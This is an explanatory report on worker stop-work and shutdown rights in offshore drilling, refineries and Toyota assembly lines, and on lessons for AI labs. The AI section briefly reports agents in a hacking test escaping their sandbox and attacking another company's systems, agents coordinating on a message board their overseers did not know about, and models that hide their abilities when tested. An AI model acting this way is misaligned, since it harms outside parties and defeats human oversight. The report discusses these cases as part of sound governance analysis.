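# Stop-Work Authority and Employee Halt Rights in High-Hazard Industries as Models for AI Labs

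## What a right to halt work is

A halt right is any formal power of an employee to stop or refuse hazardous work. Jeff Lehrmann, president of Chevron Canada Resources, described one in use to Canadian members of parliament in March 2011 (openparliament.ca, 2011). An offshore crew had checked its gear and discussed the job, and was about to lift heavy equipment by crane. The crane operator looked at the load and the cargo list, doubted the weight, and stopped the lift. The crew measured and calculated again and found the load slightly heavier than expected, though well within the crane's capacity. They repositioned it and lifted it safely, and Lehrmann said the company recognized the operator for stopping.

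Employers and regulators in oil and gas, manufacturing, nuclear power and construction give workers a right to halt work, in quite different forms. Some people now want frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, to borrow from these industries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

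### Four powers with similar names

The right to refuse is a legal right to decline one's own dangerous task without punishment. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, recounts that the US Supreme Court recognized this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) for work that an employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. Newfoundland's offshore regulator, the C-NLOPB, describes a broader version that also covers tasks dangerous to another person at the workplace. Under either version, workers can refuse only their own work, which does not by itself stop anyone else's.

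Stop-work authority (SWA) goes further than a right to refuse one's own work. An employer or regulator gives every worker the power to stop a task they believe is dangerous, including one that other people are doing. The US offshore rule (section 250.1930 in the eCFR, quoted here from FindLaw) grants both powers, allowing all personnel to "stop work or decline to perform an assigned task" when an imminent danger exists.

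Other countries give fewer people the power to stop their colleagues' work. In New Zealand, an ordinary worker may refuse to do work, and a trained health and safety representative may direct others to stop, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Who can cease work?* Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* (published by AustLII) gives representatives a similar power over their own work group, but they must normally consult the business first. Safe Work Australia says they may act without consulting if the danger is too serious and immediate to wait.

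Shutdown authority belongs to a designated, qualified person, who may take a whole unit, reactor or process out of operation. It is restricted because a refinery holds material hot, under pressure and in mid-reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained people therefore shut plants down in a set order. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Even a federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close an American plant; the Secretary of Labor has to petition a court.

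A system also has to stay safe once it has stopped. Perez gives the example of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where in July 2013 a fire broke out in the locomotive of a parked oil train. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

The power to withhold approval applies before work starts. Under a permit-to-work system, a job may not begin until an authorized person has signed for it, whereas under stop-work authority, work continues unless someone halts it. But someone can sign a permit without checking the site. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes a man who fell 30 feet through a hole in a drill floor when one of the four loose boards covering it slipped. He had a permit for the job, but nobody had inspected the site before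 issuing it.

Practitioners do not always distinguish between these powers. IMCA's *Stop work authority enforced* (2021), a bulletin from a marine contractors' association, describes how a ship's master called off the pickup of an aviation fuel tank because the landing was too small and the ship lacked suitable lifting gear. The bulletin treats this as stop-work authority, but no lift had begun, and the master's decision was more like withholding a permit.

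### Five questions to ask of any halt right

Two companies can both announce stop-work authority and mean very different things by it. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Who may stop the work? Anyone present may press the stop button on an escalator. Bringing down a chemical plant takes a qualified operator.
2. What may they stop? It may be their own task, a colleague's task, a unit or a whole site.
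3. On what evidence? WorkSafe New Zealand's summary lets a worker refuse on the belief that the work is unsafe, but a representative who directs others must "reasonably believe" that the risk is serious. Some rules also require the danger to be imminent.
4. Who may restart it? Restart authority, the power to decide that stopped work may resume, often lies with someone other than the person who stopped. On US offshore facilities one individual holds "ultimate work authority" and decides when the danger has passed, as the training provider OSHAcademy explains. In Newfoundland an unresolved refusal goes to a joint committee and then to a government safety officer.
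5. What protects the person who stopped? The threat is reprisal: dismissal, demotion, lost pay or other punishment for stopping, refusing or reporting.

Perez uses a similar scheme but separates the evidence that justifies a stop from the question of whose knowledge counts, since an organization can let anyone raise an alarm and then listen only to certified experts. Perez also treats the technical means of stopping separately, because authority over a machine is of little use if nobody can switch it off. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to act, while those involving physical harm or AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) mostly lacked the technical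 capacity. These incidents come from AI in use, so they are only indirect evidence about development inside a lab.

Rule-writers most easily neglect the conditions for restarting work. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order set no return date. The regulator lifted the order in 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop, and none of those seven fully specified when operation may resume.

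### False stops and missed stops

Strictly speaking, the crane operator made a false stop, a halt when there was no danger. The opposite error is a missed stop, a failure to halt when there was danger. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

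Reducing needless stops tends to increase missed ones, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicized because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a publicity campaign after McCluskey's death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. But well-known buttons and alarms also attract misuse. One British train operator counted 219 deliberate misuses of its emergency alarms in one year.

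The conflict exists because people have to decide on imperfect signs, such as a doubtful weight or an odd reading. Let *C* be the loss from a needless halt, and *H* the extra loss from letting a real danger continue instead of halting in time. If the probability of real danger is *p*, halting leads to a smaller loss on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 in 100. A worker who halts at exactly that probability has made the right decision and will still find no danger 99 times out of 100. Where stopping is itself hazardous, *C* is larger and the threshold is higher, which is a fair argument for leaving plant shutdowns to trained operators.

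A halt right that protects only workers who turn out to be correct will not work well, because most justified halts over severe dangers may be false alarms. A specialist interviewed by the trade magazine Safety+Health says that workers who see a colleague singled out or teased for stopping a job will not speak up about the next hazard. Another, Bertolet, warns that frequent use of stop-work authority is a sign of a larger problem, and that relying on it can shift responsibility for safety from the employer to the workers.

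Better information can reduce both errors at once, as re-measuring the load did for the crane crew. Poor information can also make one error lead to the other. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signaled high pressure before a toxic release that killed four workers. The operators attributed the alarms to a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes because, in their experience, this alarm usually didn't indicate anything serious.

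### Where halt rights came from

The right to refuse work comes from labor law, where it protects the individual employee. Accident investigations pushed regulators to create powers to halt whole processes. California, for example, wrote its refinery rule after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The andon comes from quality control and is a cord or button that a production worker uses to call for help. If the problem is not fixed in time, the line stops. Toyota developed the andon to catch defects as well as dangers.

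The practice of letting junior staff stop large operations dates back to at least the nineteenth century. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal too.

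### What there is to halt in AI development

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers adjust these weights until the model performs well. The run begins with pre-training, mostly on text, and continues with post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Large runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pausing one is technically simple, but getting permission takes time, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report on how a government-run AI project could limit its risks.

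An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Staff run evaluations during and after training, and the tests themselves can be hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be sealed. The agents broke out to the internet, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

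Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. The public doesn't see this use, but someone could steal the weights, or the model could act against its developers' intentions while it has access to their systems. After release, outsiders have access too, but a lab that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models. Because the company could not sort users by nationality, it cut off everyone, then restored access in stages. A lab that has published the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

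An AI lab can halt some activities while others continue. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra, then an unreleased model, were also waiting for stronger security. Smaller training runs and customer products continued, so the pause was more like shutting down one unit of a refinery than the whole site.

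OpenAI paused partly because of its safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, or for a halt. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its framework. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that point. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

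A lab can also rewrite its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, then rolled back the commitment in February 2026. A company's promise to halt also does not, on its own, give any employee the power to make it halt.

One of OpenAI's August procedures comes closer to doing so. When automated monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This may cause some unnecessary pauses, but it reduces the risk of missing a necessary one.

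The case for giving such power to safety staff, the employees who test models, assess their risks or build safeguards, is largely that they would learn of dangers early. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the technical teams working directly with a model will be the first to know. New abilities can appear without warning during training, and the people running the tests see the raw results, while executives usually get a summary later. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may not show their full abilities, so the early evidence may be a strange pattern in a log that only a specialist would find alarming. But executives will learn of some other dangers first, such as a diplomatic crisis over the project.

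However, people who work close to a model may still miss a problem. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been coordinating through a message board that its employees did not know about. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

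## Oil and gas: authority to stop a task or shut down a unit

The US offshore oil and gas rule lets anyone stop a dangerous job, while California's refinery rule lets only a qualified operator shut down a unit. Regulators wrote both rules after disasters at sites where company policy already allowed workers to stop work, so the accidents are as informative as the rules.

### The US offshore rule

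The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulates oil and gas work on the federal seabed. Each company that runs a facility there must maintain a written safety and environmental management program, and in April 2013 the bureau added stop-work authority to the program's required elements. The current requirements are in sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of the eCFR.

The power applies when there is an "imminent risk or danger". The state of the workplace or the way people are working there meets this definition if one could reasonably expect it to kill or seriously injure someone, or to do significant harm to the environment. The environmental part covers land, air, mineral deposits and the marine, coastal or human environment, so a worker may stop a job that threatens a spill, even if nobody aboard is at risk. The definition has no time limit, but a company could argue from the ordinary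 meaning of "imminent" that a slow hazard such as corrosion doesn't count.

The company's procedures must give all personnel the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop the work or decline the task. Personnel includes contract workers, who usually make up most of the people on a drilling rig. The word "responsibility" makes stopping a duty as well as a right, so managers can blame workers after an accident for not stopping, as they did at a California refinery in 1999. The section offers no remedy to workers who suffer reprisal, so they have to rely on anti-reprisal statutes.

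Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops safely and in an orderly way, which may take a few minutes if a load is in the air.

The holder of ultimate work authority decides when work may resume, and the rule requires that decision to be put in writing as soon as practicable. Work can resume without the agreement of the person who stopped it, and the rule gives that person no right to hear the reasons for the decision.

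Ultimate work authority is the power to make final decisions about activities on the facility. The company must have a process for identifying who holds it, and everyone aboard must know who that is at all times, including when the authority passes to someone else. If several facilities are attached or working close together, one person must have this authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, whoever holds the authority may take whatever action they judge most effective.

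New personnel learn the stop-work procedures at orientation, and crews review them at every safety meeting. The procedures must also appear in every job safety analysis, in which a supervisor and crew list the steps of a single task, such as a lift or a weld, with the hazards of each step and the precautions. The rule also requires a separate hazards analysis for the whole facility, but companies do not have to mention stop-work authority there. Workers therefore encounter the authority mainly in connection with small jobs. Companies must keep records of the training for two years, but the stop-work section does not require them to count how often anyone stops work.

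### What happened on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven workers died, the rig sank, and the well leaked for 87 days. The offshore regulator had proposed a fairly narrow safety management rule in 2009. It issued a broader one in October 2010 and added sections on stop-work authority and ultimate work authority in 2013.

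The second of these sections closely corresponds to a failure on the Deepwater Horizon. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation found that command of the rig was split between its installation manager and its master. The manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the master was supposed to take over in an emergency. When the explosions began, the master did not take over immediately, and he asked the manager for permission to disconnect from the well.

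BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, however, already had policies that let workers stop an unsafe job. The federal offshore regulator's 2011 investigation report listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout. The 2013 rule made a common company policy a legal requirement, but it would not have given this crew any new authority.

Some evidence suggests that the crew feared reprisal. The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill described a survey of the crew from March 2010, a few weeks before the explosion. About 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. That figure is high, but the question covered reporting in general, and other people's fears as well as the respondent's own. The same survey found the rig relatively strong in many aspects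 of safety management.

The commission's account of the last hours points more to misjudgment than to fear. The crew tested the well by lowering the pressure inside it to see whether anything would flow in. Pressure on the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it, repeated the test on a different line and concluded the well was sealed. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for interpreting the test. Workers have no reason to stop if they believe a test has gone well, whatever their employer has promised them.

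### The Richmond refinery fire

The Canadian crane operator whom Jeff Lehrmann praised in March 2011 worked under a Chevron stop-work program. Chevron's corporate policy covers both drilling and refining, and it gives any individual the responsibility and authority to stop work when an unsafe condition could lead to an "undesirable event". Nobody used that authority at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012.

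The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules or fines.

The pipe that failed carried light gas oil, a flammable product of crude oil, from a distillation column at about 315 gallons a minute. Sulfur compounds in hot oil gradually thin steel pipes, up to 16 times faster where the steel contains very little silicon. The 52-inch section that ruptured contained only 0.01% silicon, while the elbow just upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned much less. Inspectors could therefore learn little about one piece of pipe by measuring the piece next to it.

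In the ten years before the fire, a few Chevron specialists recommended several times that the refinery either inspect every component of the line or replace it with a better steel. Chevron's own engineering company recommended full inspections of such lines in a formal report in September 2009. The refinery did not follow the advice effectively. A legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026) adds that workers at one of the Richmond plants told a state investigator in 2011 that "operators get ignored", and that they had told their supervisors they were concerned about corrosion.

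On August 6, 2012, an operator found the pipe leaking. Insulation covered the pipe, so the crew could not see exactly where it was leaking. Contractors put up scaffolding beneath the leak, and firefighters tried to pull the insulation off with a pike pole, a long pole with a metal point. A fire broke out, and they extinguished it. The crude unit kept running while they worked on the insulation. Investigators later found that the tip of the pole matched what looked like a puncture in the section that failed.

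At about 6:31 p.m. the pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped, some on their hands and knees, before the cloud ignited two minutes later. The other, a firefighter, was inside a fire engine when the fireball reached it, and escaped through the flames in his protective gear. Six employees suffered minor injuries. Residents of Richmond and two neighboring communities had to shelter indoors until 11:12 that night. In the following weeks about 15,000 people sought medical treatment for problems such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

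Some of the people around the pipe wanted to shut the unit down. One employee told CSB investigators about saying that the crew should shut down if they could not isolate the pipe, and then walking away "because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suspected that the leak was higher up than the others believed and asked whether they should stop and rethink the job. According to this employee, the operations managers replied that it was an emergency and the work had to happen right away. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee gave up, not wanting to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

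No one formally invoked stop-work authority. The two employees who had recommended a shutdown left the final decision to the managers. They could easily do this without feeling that they had failed to act, because in most workplaces a conscientious person raises the matter and leaves it there. The managers treated the emergency as a reason to keep going, although under the company's policy an unsafe condition was a reason to stop.

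### Task hazards and process safety hazards

According to the CSB, Richmond employees had used stop-work authority successfully in other situations, when someone skipped a step in a procedure, worked in unsafe weather, wore the wrong protective equipment or took poor precautions at height.

These are task hazards, which mostly threaten the people doing one job and which a colleague can usually see. A written standard often covers them, so a worker who stops the job over a missing harness does not have to argue that harnesses matter, and work resumes once the crew fetches one.

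A process safety hazard is a hazard of the plant as a whole, such as a leak or an explosion. Nobody standing beside the Richmond pipe could see how thin its wall was. Operators, firefighters and managers had to work out together what the leak meant, and the remedy was to shut down an entire crude unit. Anyone who demanded a shutdown and was wrong would have cost the company a great deal of money, and all their coworkers would have known.

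That does not mean a shutdown requires stronger evidence. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $5 million and a fire costs $500 million more than halting in time. On the formula given earlier, *C* / (*C* + *H*), the company should shut down if the chance of a fire is above about 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but if hot, flammable oil is leaking from a pipe that no one can isolate, the chance of a fire could easily be higher than that. The employee who speaks up, however, personally bears the embarrassment of a false stop and gains very little of the money that a correct one saves. Stopping a task over a missing harness risks only slight embarrassment, so the employee's interest is much closer to the company's.

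### The case for criteria fixed in advance

The CSB had criticized reliance on stop-work authority before. In February 1999 a fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in Martinez, also in California, killed four workers and critically injured another during a job to replace a line. Tosco's managers said afterward that workers had the authority to stop unsafe work and should have stopped this job.

The investigators called stop-work authority desirable if a company properly encourages it, but less effective than planning the job well. Workers have to use it once the job is under way, when the pressure to finish is greater, partly because idle contractors and equipment are costing the company money. They may also have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions.

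After Richmond, the CSB added that a worker using stop-work authority has to dissent from a group that may already have settled on a plan. Some workers think the decision belongs to someone more senior, while others don't want to delay the job or are afraid of reprisal. The board cited a survey of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, in which staying silent was common. The authority is also used only after the other barriers have failed, often during an emergency. Safety engineers rank protective measures by reliability, with removing the hazard at the top and written procedures near the bottom. The CSB placed stop-work authority below written procedures because it depends on one person's decision at the time.

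It recommended that companies decide beforehand which conditions call for a shutdown. People responding to a leak then only have to check whether it meets the written conditions, and shut down if it does. They don't have to persuade a manager that the situation is dangerous, and nobody takes the blame personally for stopping. Chevron wrote a leak response protocol of this kind after the fire, and the CSB urged other refiners and petrochemical companies to do the same.

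The CSB's argument for fixed shutdown criteria seems to apply to the Deepwater Horizon too, where a written standard for reading the pressure test might have ended the discussion. But the evidence is limited. Because the CSB investigates accidents, it studies the occasions when nobody stopped the work, and rarely those when a worker's objection shut a unit down and nothing happened. Its argument rests on a handful of cases and sensible reasoning about how people behave, and it didn't compare refineries that have fixed shutdown criteria with those that don't.

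Its own report also shows how a fixed criterion can fail. Chevron had an alert thickness of 0.14 inches for the Richmond pipe, meant to prompt action before the wall became dangerously thin. A design engineer then calculated that a short stretch near a pump could be structurally sound at 0.036 inches. An inspector thought this applied to the whole line, and the two never met to clear up the misunderstanding. The refinery therefore lowered the alert thickness to 0.1 inches and scheduled the pipe's replacement for 2016. Chevron did not require several people to formally review a change to an alert thickness before it was made.

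Fixed criteria move some of the human judgment to an earlier, calmer time, though people can still get it wrong then. The criteria are also only as reliable as the arrangements for changing them. They cover only the situations people anticipated, so it is still useful to have someone on the spot who can notice something odd.

### Can the CSB hold both positions?

In October 2014, three months before it published these criticisms, the CSB recommended that California expand stop-work authority so that refinery workers and their representatives could halt work they perceived as unsafe "until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes". The final report repeats this recommendation in a footnote to its discussion of why stop-work authority fails.

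The two positions are compatible if companies treat stop-work authority as a backup. Suppose fixed criteria catch 90 of every 100 dangerous situations and workers catch 3 of the remaining 10. The number missed falls from 10 to 7, so the second safeguard is worth having even though it is weak.

Now suppose that managers, reassured that anyone can stop the job, write looser criteria that catch only 80. Workers still catch 30% of the remaining 20, so the plant misses 14. It would be safer with good criteria and no stop-work authority. These numbers are also made up, but Tosco's managers showed the same reliance on workers when they pointed to the workers' authority to stop a job that the company should have planned better.

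The recommendation would also have fixed some of the weaknesses the CSB described. If a representative can stop the work, a lone employee does not have to confront a supervisor. Keeping the stop in force until someone resolves the matter prevents a manager from simply repeating the order, and the employer has a reason to take the objection seriously because a regulator might step in. The recommendation would not help a crew that has misread the danger or make it easier to think clearly in an emergency, so there is still a case for written criteria even if workers have much stronger rights.

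### California's three levels

California rewrote its refinery rule after the fire. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board adopted the new version unanimously in May 2017, and it took effect that October. The text is in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, section 5189.1 of Title 8 of the state's regulations. Subsection (q) requires each refinery to have stop-work procedures with three levels of authority:

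- Any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee, again including contractors' employees, may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it partly or completely shut down an operation or process because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order that shutdown.

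A qualified operator is someone whom the employer has designated and who has shown, through a training program, that they can safely carry out all assigned duties. The first level is a right to refuse, the second is a formal right to give advice, and the third is shutdown authority.

| | US offshore rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | All personnel, including contractors | Anyone may refuse a task; the qualified operator in charge may shut down a unit |
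| What may they stop? | Any work that creates the danger | Their own task, or part or all of a process |
| On what evidence? | A reasonable expectation of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | For a refusal, a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm; for a shutdown, a process safety hazard |
| Who may restart? | The holder of ultimate work authority | The stop-work provisions name nobody |
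| What protects the person? | Company procedures must promise freedom from reprisal | The stop-work provisions contain no promise; state labor law protects some refusals |
| What must the company record? | The decision to resume | Every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down |

The duty to keep records is a useful addition. At Richmond, a recommendation to shut down could be just a passing remark. A refinery must now document it, which gives the person who made it some standing and leaves evidence for investigators. Having to document the recommendation may also make an operator think harder before dismissing it.

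However, the operator does not have to explain a refusal to shut down. The stop-work provisions require a record of the shutdown recommendation but set no requirements for the response. By contrast, the refinery must answer an employee's written hazard report in writing within 30 days and keep a record of the answer. It may reject a recommendation from one of its own hazard-analysis teams only in writing and for specified reasons, and may not call the recommendation infeasible because of cost alone. Nobody should be filling in forms during an emergency, but the rule could have required the operator to explain the refusal afterward.

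The rule's three levels alone might not have prevented the Richmond fire. Employees did recommend a shutdown, and Chevron's policy already allowed them to do more than recommend. The rule makes clear that the operator in charge can act without waiting for a manager, but that operator would have been in the same group and heard the same insistence that the job could not wait.

Other parts of section 5189.1 come closer to what the CSB wanted. A refinery's operating procedures must specify the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and the operator's authority to carry it out. The refinery must satisfy one of several safety conditions before letting employees near a leak. It must also assess its safety culture at least every five years, including whether bonus schemes discourage people from reporting hazards and whether process safety takes priority in an emergency. Employees can report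 hazards anonymously, which suits a slow problem like corrosion better than stop-work authority does.

California's rule gives ordinary workers less than the CSB requested. They cannot halt a process themselves while they wait for the employer to resolve their concern, and the stop-work provisions give the regulator no role in settling disputes. However, the rule covers both written shutdown conditions and the power to shut down, so an operator who shuts down a unit can often point to a condition that the company itself wrote.

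### The attempt to change the refinery rule

The Western States Petroleum Association, which represents oil companies, filed two lawsuits against the rule in 2019 and settled with the state in 2024. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) explains that the state agreed to propose amendments and put them through the normal public comment process, without a guarantee that the Standards Board would adopt them.

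The proposed text, which the California Department of Industrial Relations published in November 2025, would leave the three levels of stop-work authority unchanged. It would mainly change how workers take part in safety reviews and investigations. A union could no longer send a representative from outside the site. It would also lose its right to select employees for safety teams, and the refinery's written participation plan would determine how they were chosen. A refinery would satisfy its duty to allow "effective participation" by giving advance notice and considering what participants said, and it would not have to wait if a union failed to name someone. The text would also narrow the definition of a major change to a plant, which triggers extra safety reviews.

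The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Notice of Public Hearing* described the changes as clarifications that would simplify compliance. The United Steelworkers, which represents refinery workers, argued that the changes would severely weaken the rule. The union had a reasonable complaint about who would choose the workers' representatives, but some of the public argument was imprecise. Gruenberg (2026), in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, wrote that the agreement would bar union representatives and other workers from the reviews, but the proposal still allowed both to take part if they worked on site. The union also described the 2017 rule as letting employees shut down a dangerous process, but most employees may only recommend a shutdown.

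State senator Lena Gonzalez tried to protect the rule's provisions on employee participation, including all three levels of stop-work authority, by copying them into a bill, SB 966. The bill gave employers until April 1, 2027 to have the procedures in place. A statute would have been harder to weaken, because the Standards Board can amend its own regulations but cannot override the legislature.

The petroleum association called the bill largely redundant and objected to the union's power to select employees, which it said conflicted with federal labor law. The California Department of Finance also opposed the bill in its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 30 to 9 in May 2026, and the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it 11 to 4 in August. On August 31, Assembly Member Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters,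 and it went no further that session.

In September 2026 the Standards Board voted unanimously against the amendments, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). The 2017 rule therefore remains in force, which makes the bill less urgent. The California Environmental Protection Agency did finalize amendments to a separate set of refinery safety rules in response to the settlement, LAist reports. Now that the board has rejected the changes, the settlement allows the petroleum association to renew its lawsuits.

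## Manufacturing: the andon cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can initiate a stop, even over a crooked screw, whereas only a qualified operator may shut down a unit in a California refinery. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, describes how Laura Wilshire found a problem with a seatbelt fitting at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. She pulled a cord, and five teammates gathered round. They soon saw why the part was not screwed in properly and fixed it. Workers at the plant were pulling the cord about 2,000 times a week.

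### From the pull to the stop

Toyota set out the procedure in a 1992 booklet, which the consultant Mark Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). He adds details from a handbook by Jeff Liker and a coauthor, Meier, in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). On a final assembly line, where the cars move steadily past the workers, the steps are:

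1. A worker notices something abnormal, such as a bad part or a job running late, and pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button.
2. An alarm sounds, and a numbered lamp on a large signboard shows which station needs help.
3. The team leader hurries to the station while the line keeps moving.
4. If they clear the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again, and the line never stops.
5. If they do not, the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where each worker has finished one complete job.
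6. The line stays stopped until they solve the problem. More senior people join in if necessary, and according to The Systems Thinker (2010) this can eventually bring the plant manager to the spot.

The leader usually has 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops. This delay also protects work in progress elsewhere on the line, because an immediate stop would interrupt many other workers mid-task and might lead them to make new mistakes.

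Most pulls of the andon cord don't stop anything, and when a stop does happen, it affects one segment of the line. Small stocks of partly built cars between segments, no more than about 10 minutes of work in total, keep the next segment going for a while. Many people nonetheless believe that each pull stops the whole factory at once, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) repeats this in a proposal for AI labs. Toyota has encouraged the belief with shorthand, as when Toyota UK Magazine's *Andon* tells readers that every employee may stop the production line.

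A worker on Toyota's line can pull the cord over anything that prevents them from completing the job properly, whereas the offshore rule requires a grave danger. Someone with the authority to restart the line is also nearby, while an offshore crew has to wait for the holder of ultimate work authority. At NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors (GM), that person was the team leader, an hourly employee who was responsible for five to seven people, filled in for absent workers and trained new ones.

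### Jidoka, and the change from cords to buttons

The andon is based on the principle of jidoka, which Toyota translates as "autonomation". Under this principle, a machine should stop itself when something goes wrong, so that it doesn't keep making defective products and nobody has to watch it. Toyota traces the idea to its group's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, who invented a loom that stopped automatically when a thread broke or ran out.

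The andon applies the same principle to manual work, with the worker in place of the sensor. Toyota installed the first andon on an engine machining line at what is now its Honsha plant, according to an account by a writer named Harada in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026).

Stopping production early keeps a defect from reaching the next stage and prevents the factory from making a series of bad parts. According to Lean Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Line Stop*, mass producers traditionally preferred to keep their equipment running, even when they knew about defects. A speaker on the radio program *This American Life*, excerpted in *NUMMI* (2018), recalled being impressed when workers stopped a line to repair a badly threaded bolt. The alternative was to send the car on, let others build over the bolt, and later remove those parts to reach it.

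Toyota has been replacing the cords with yellow call buttons at waist height, which serve the same purpose. A subsidiary's plant in Miyagi used them first, and Toyota's Tsutsumi plant switched in 2013, according to an Automotive News story quoted in The Lean Thinker's *Oh No! Toyota is “Cutting the andon cord!”* (2014). Gardner Web's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons* notes that the buttons reduce clutter and are easier to move because they are wireless.

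### What a pull costs

Some of the few figures for both cord pulls and lost time come from New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) quotes NUMMI's vice president for manufacturing, Gary Convis, who estimated that the final assembly line had about 100 pulls a day and stopped for about 30 minutes per shift.

The plant ran two shifts, so each had about 50 pulls and 30 minutes of lost time. If every pull had stopped the line, the average stop would have lasted 36 seconds. Convis said that many pulls did not stop it, so the actual stops were probably longer. They would have averaged 72 seconds if half the pulls stopped the line, or three minutes if one in five did. These estimates would be too high if some of the lost time had other causes, such as missing parts. Thirty minutes is about 6% of an eight-hour shift, or roughly 30 cars if the line makes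 one a minute.

Convis did not say what share of pulls became stops, but invented numbers can show the value of the short delay. Suppose workers pull the cord 1,000 times in an eight-hour shift. They and their leaders clear 95% of the problems in time, and the other 50 pulls stop the line for 30 seconds each, for a total of 25 minutes. If all 1,000 pulls had stopped the line for 30 seconds, it would have lost 500 minutes, which is longer than the shift.

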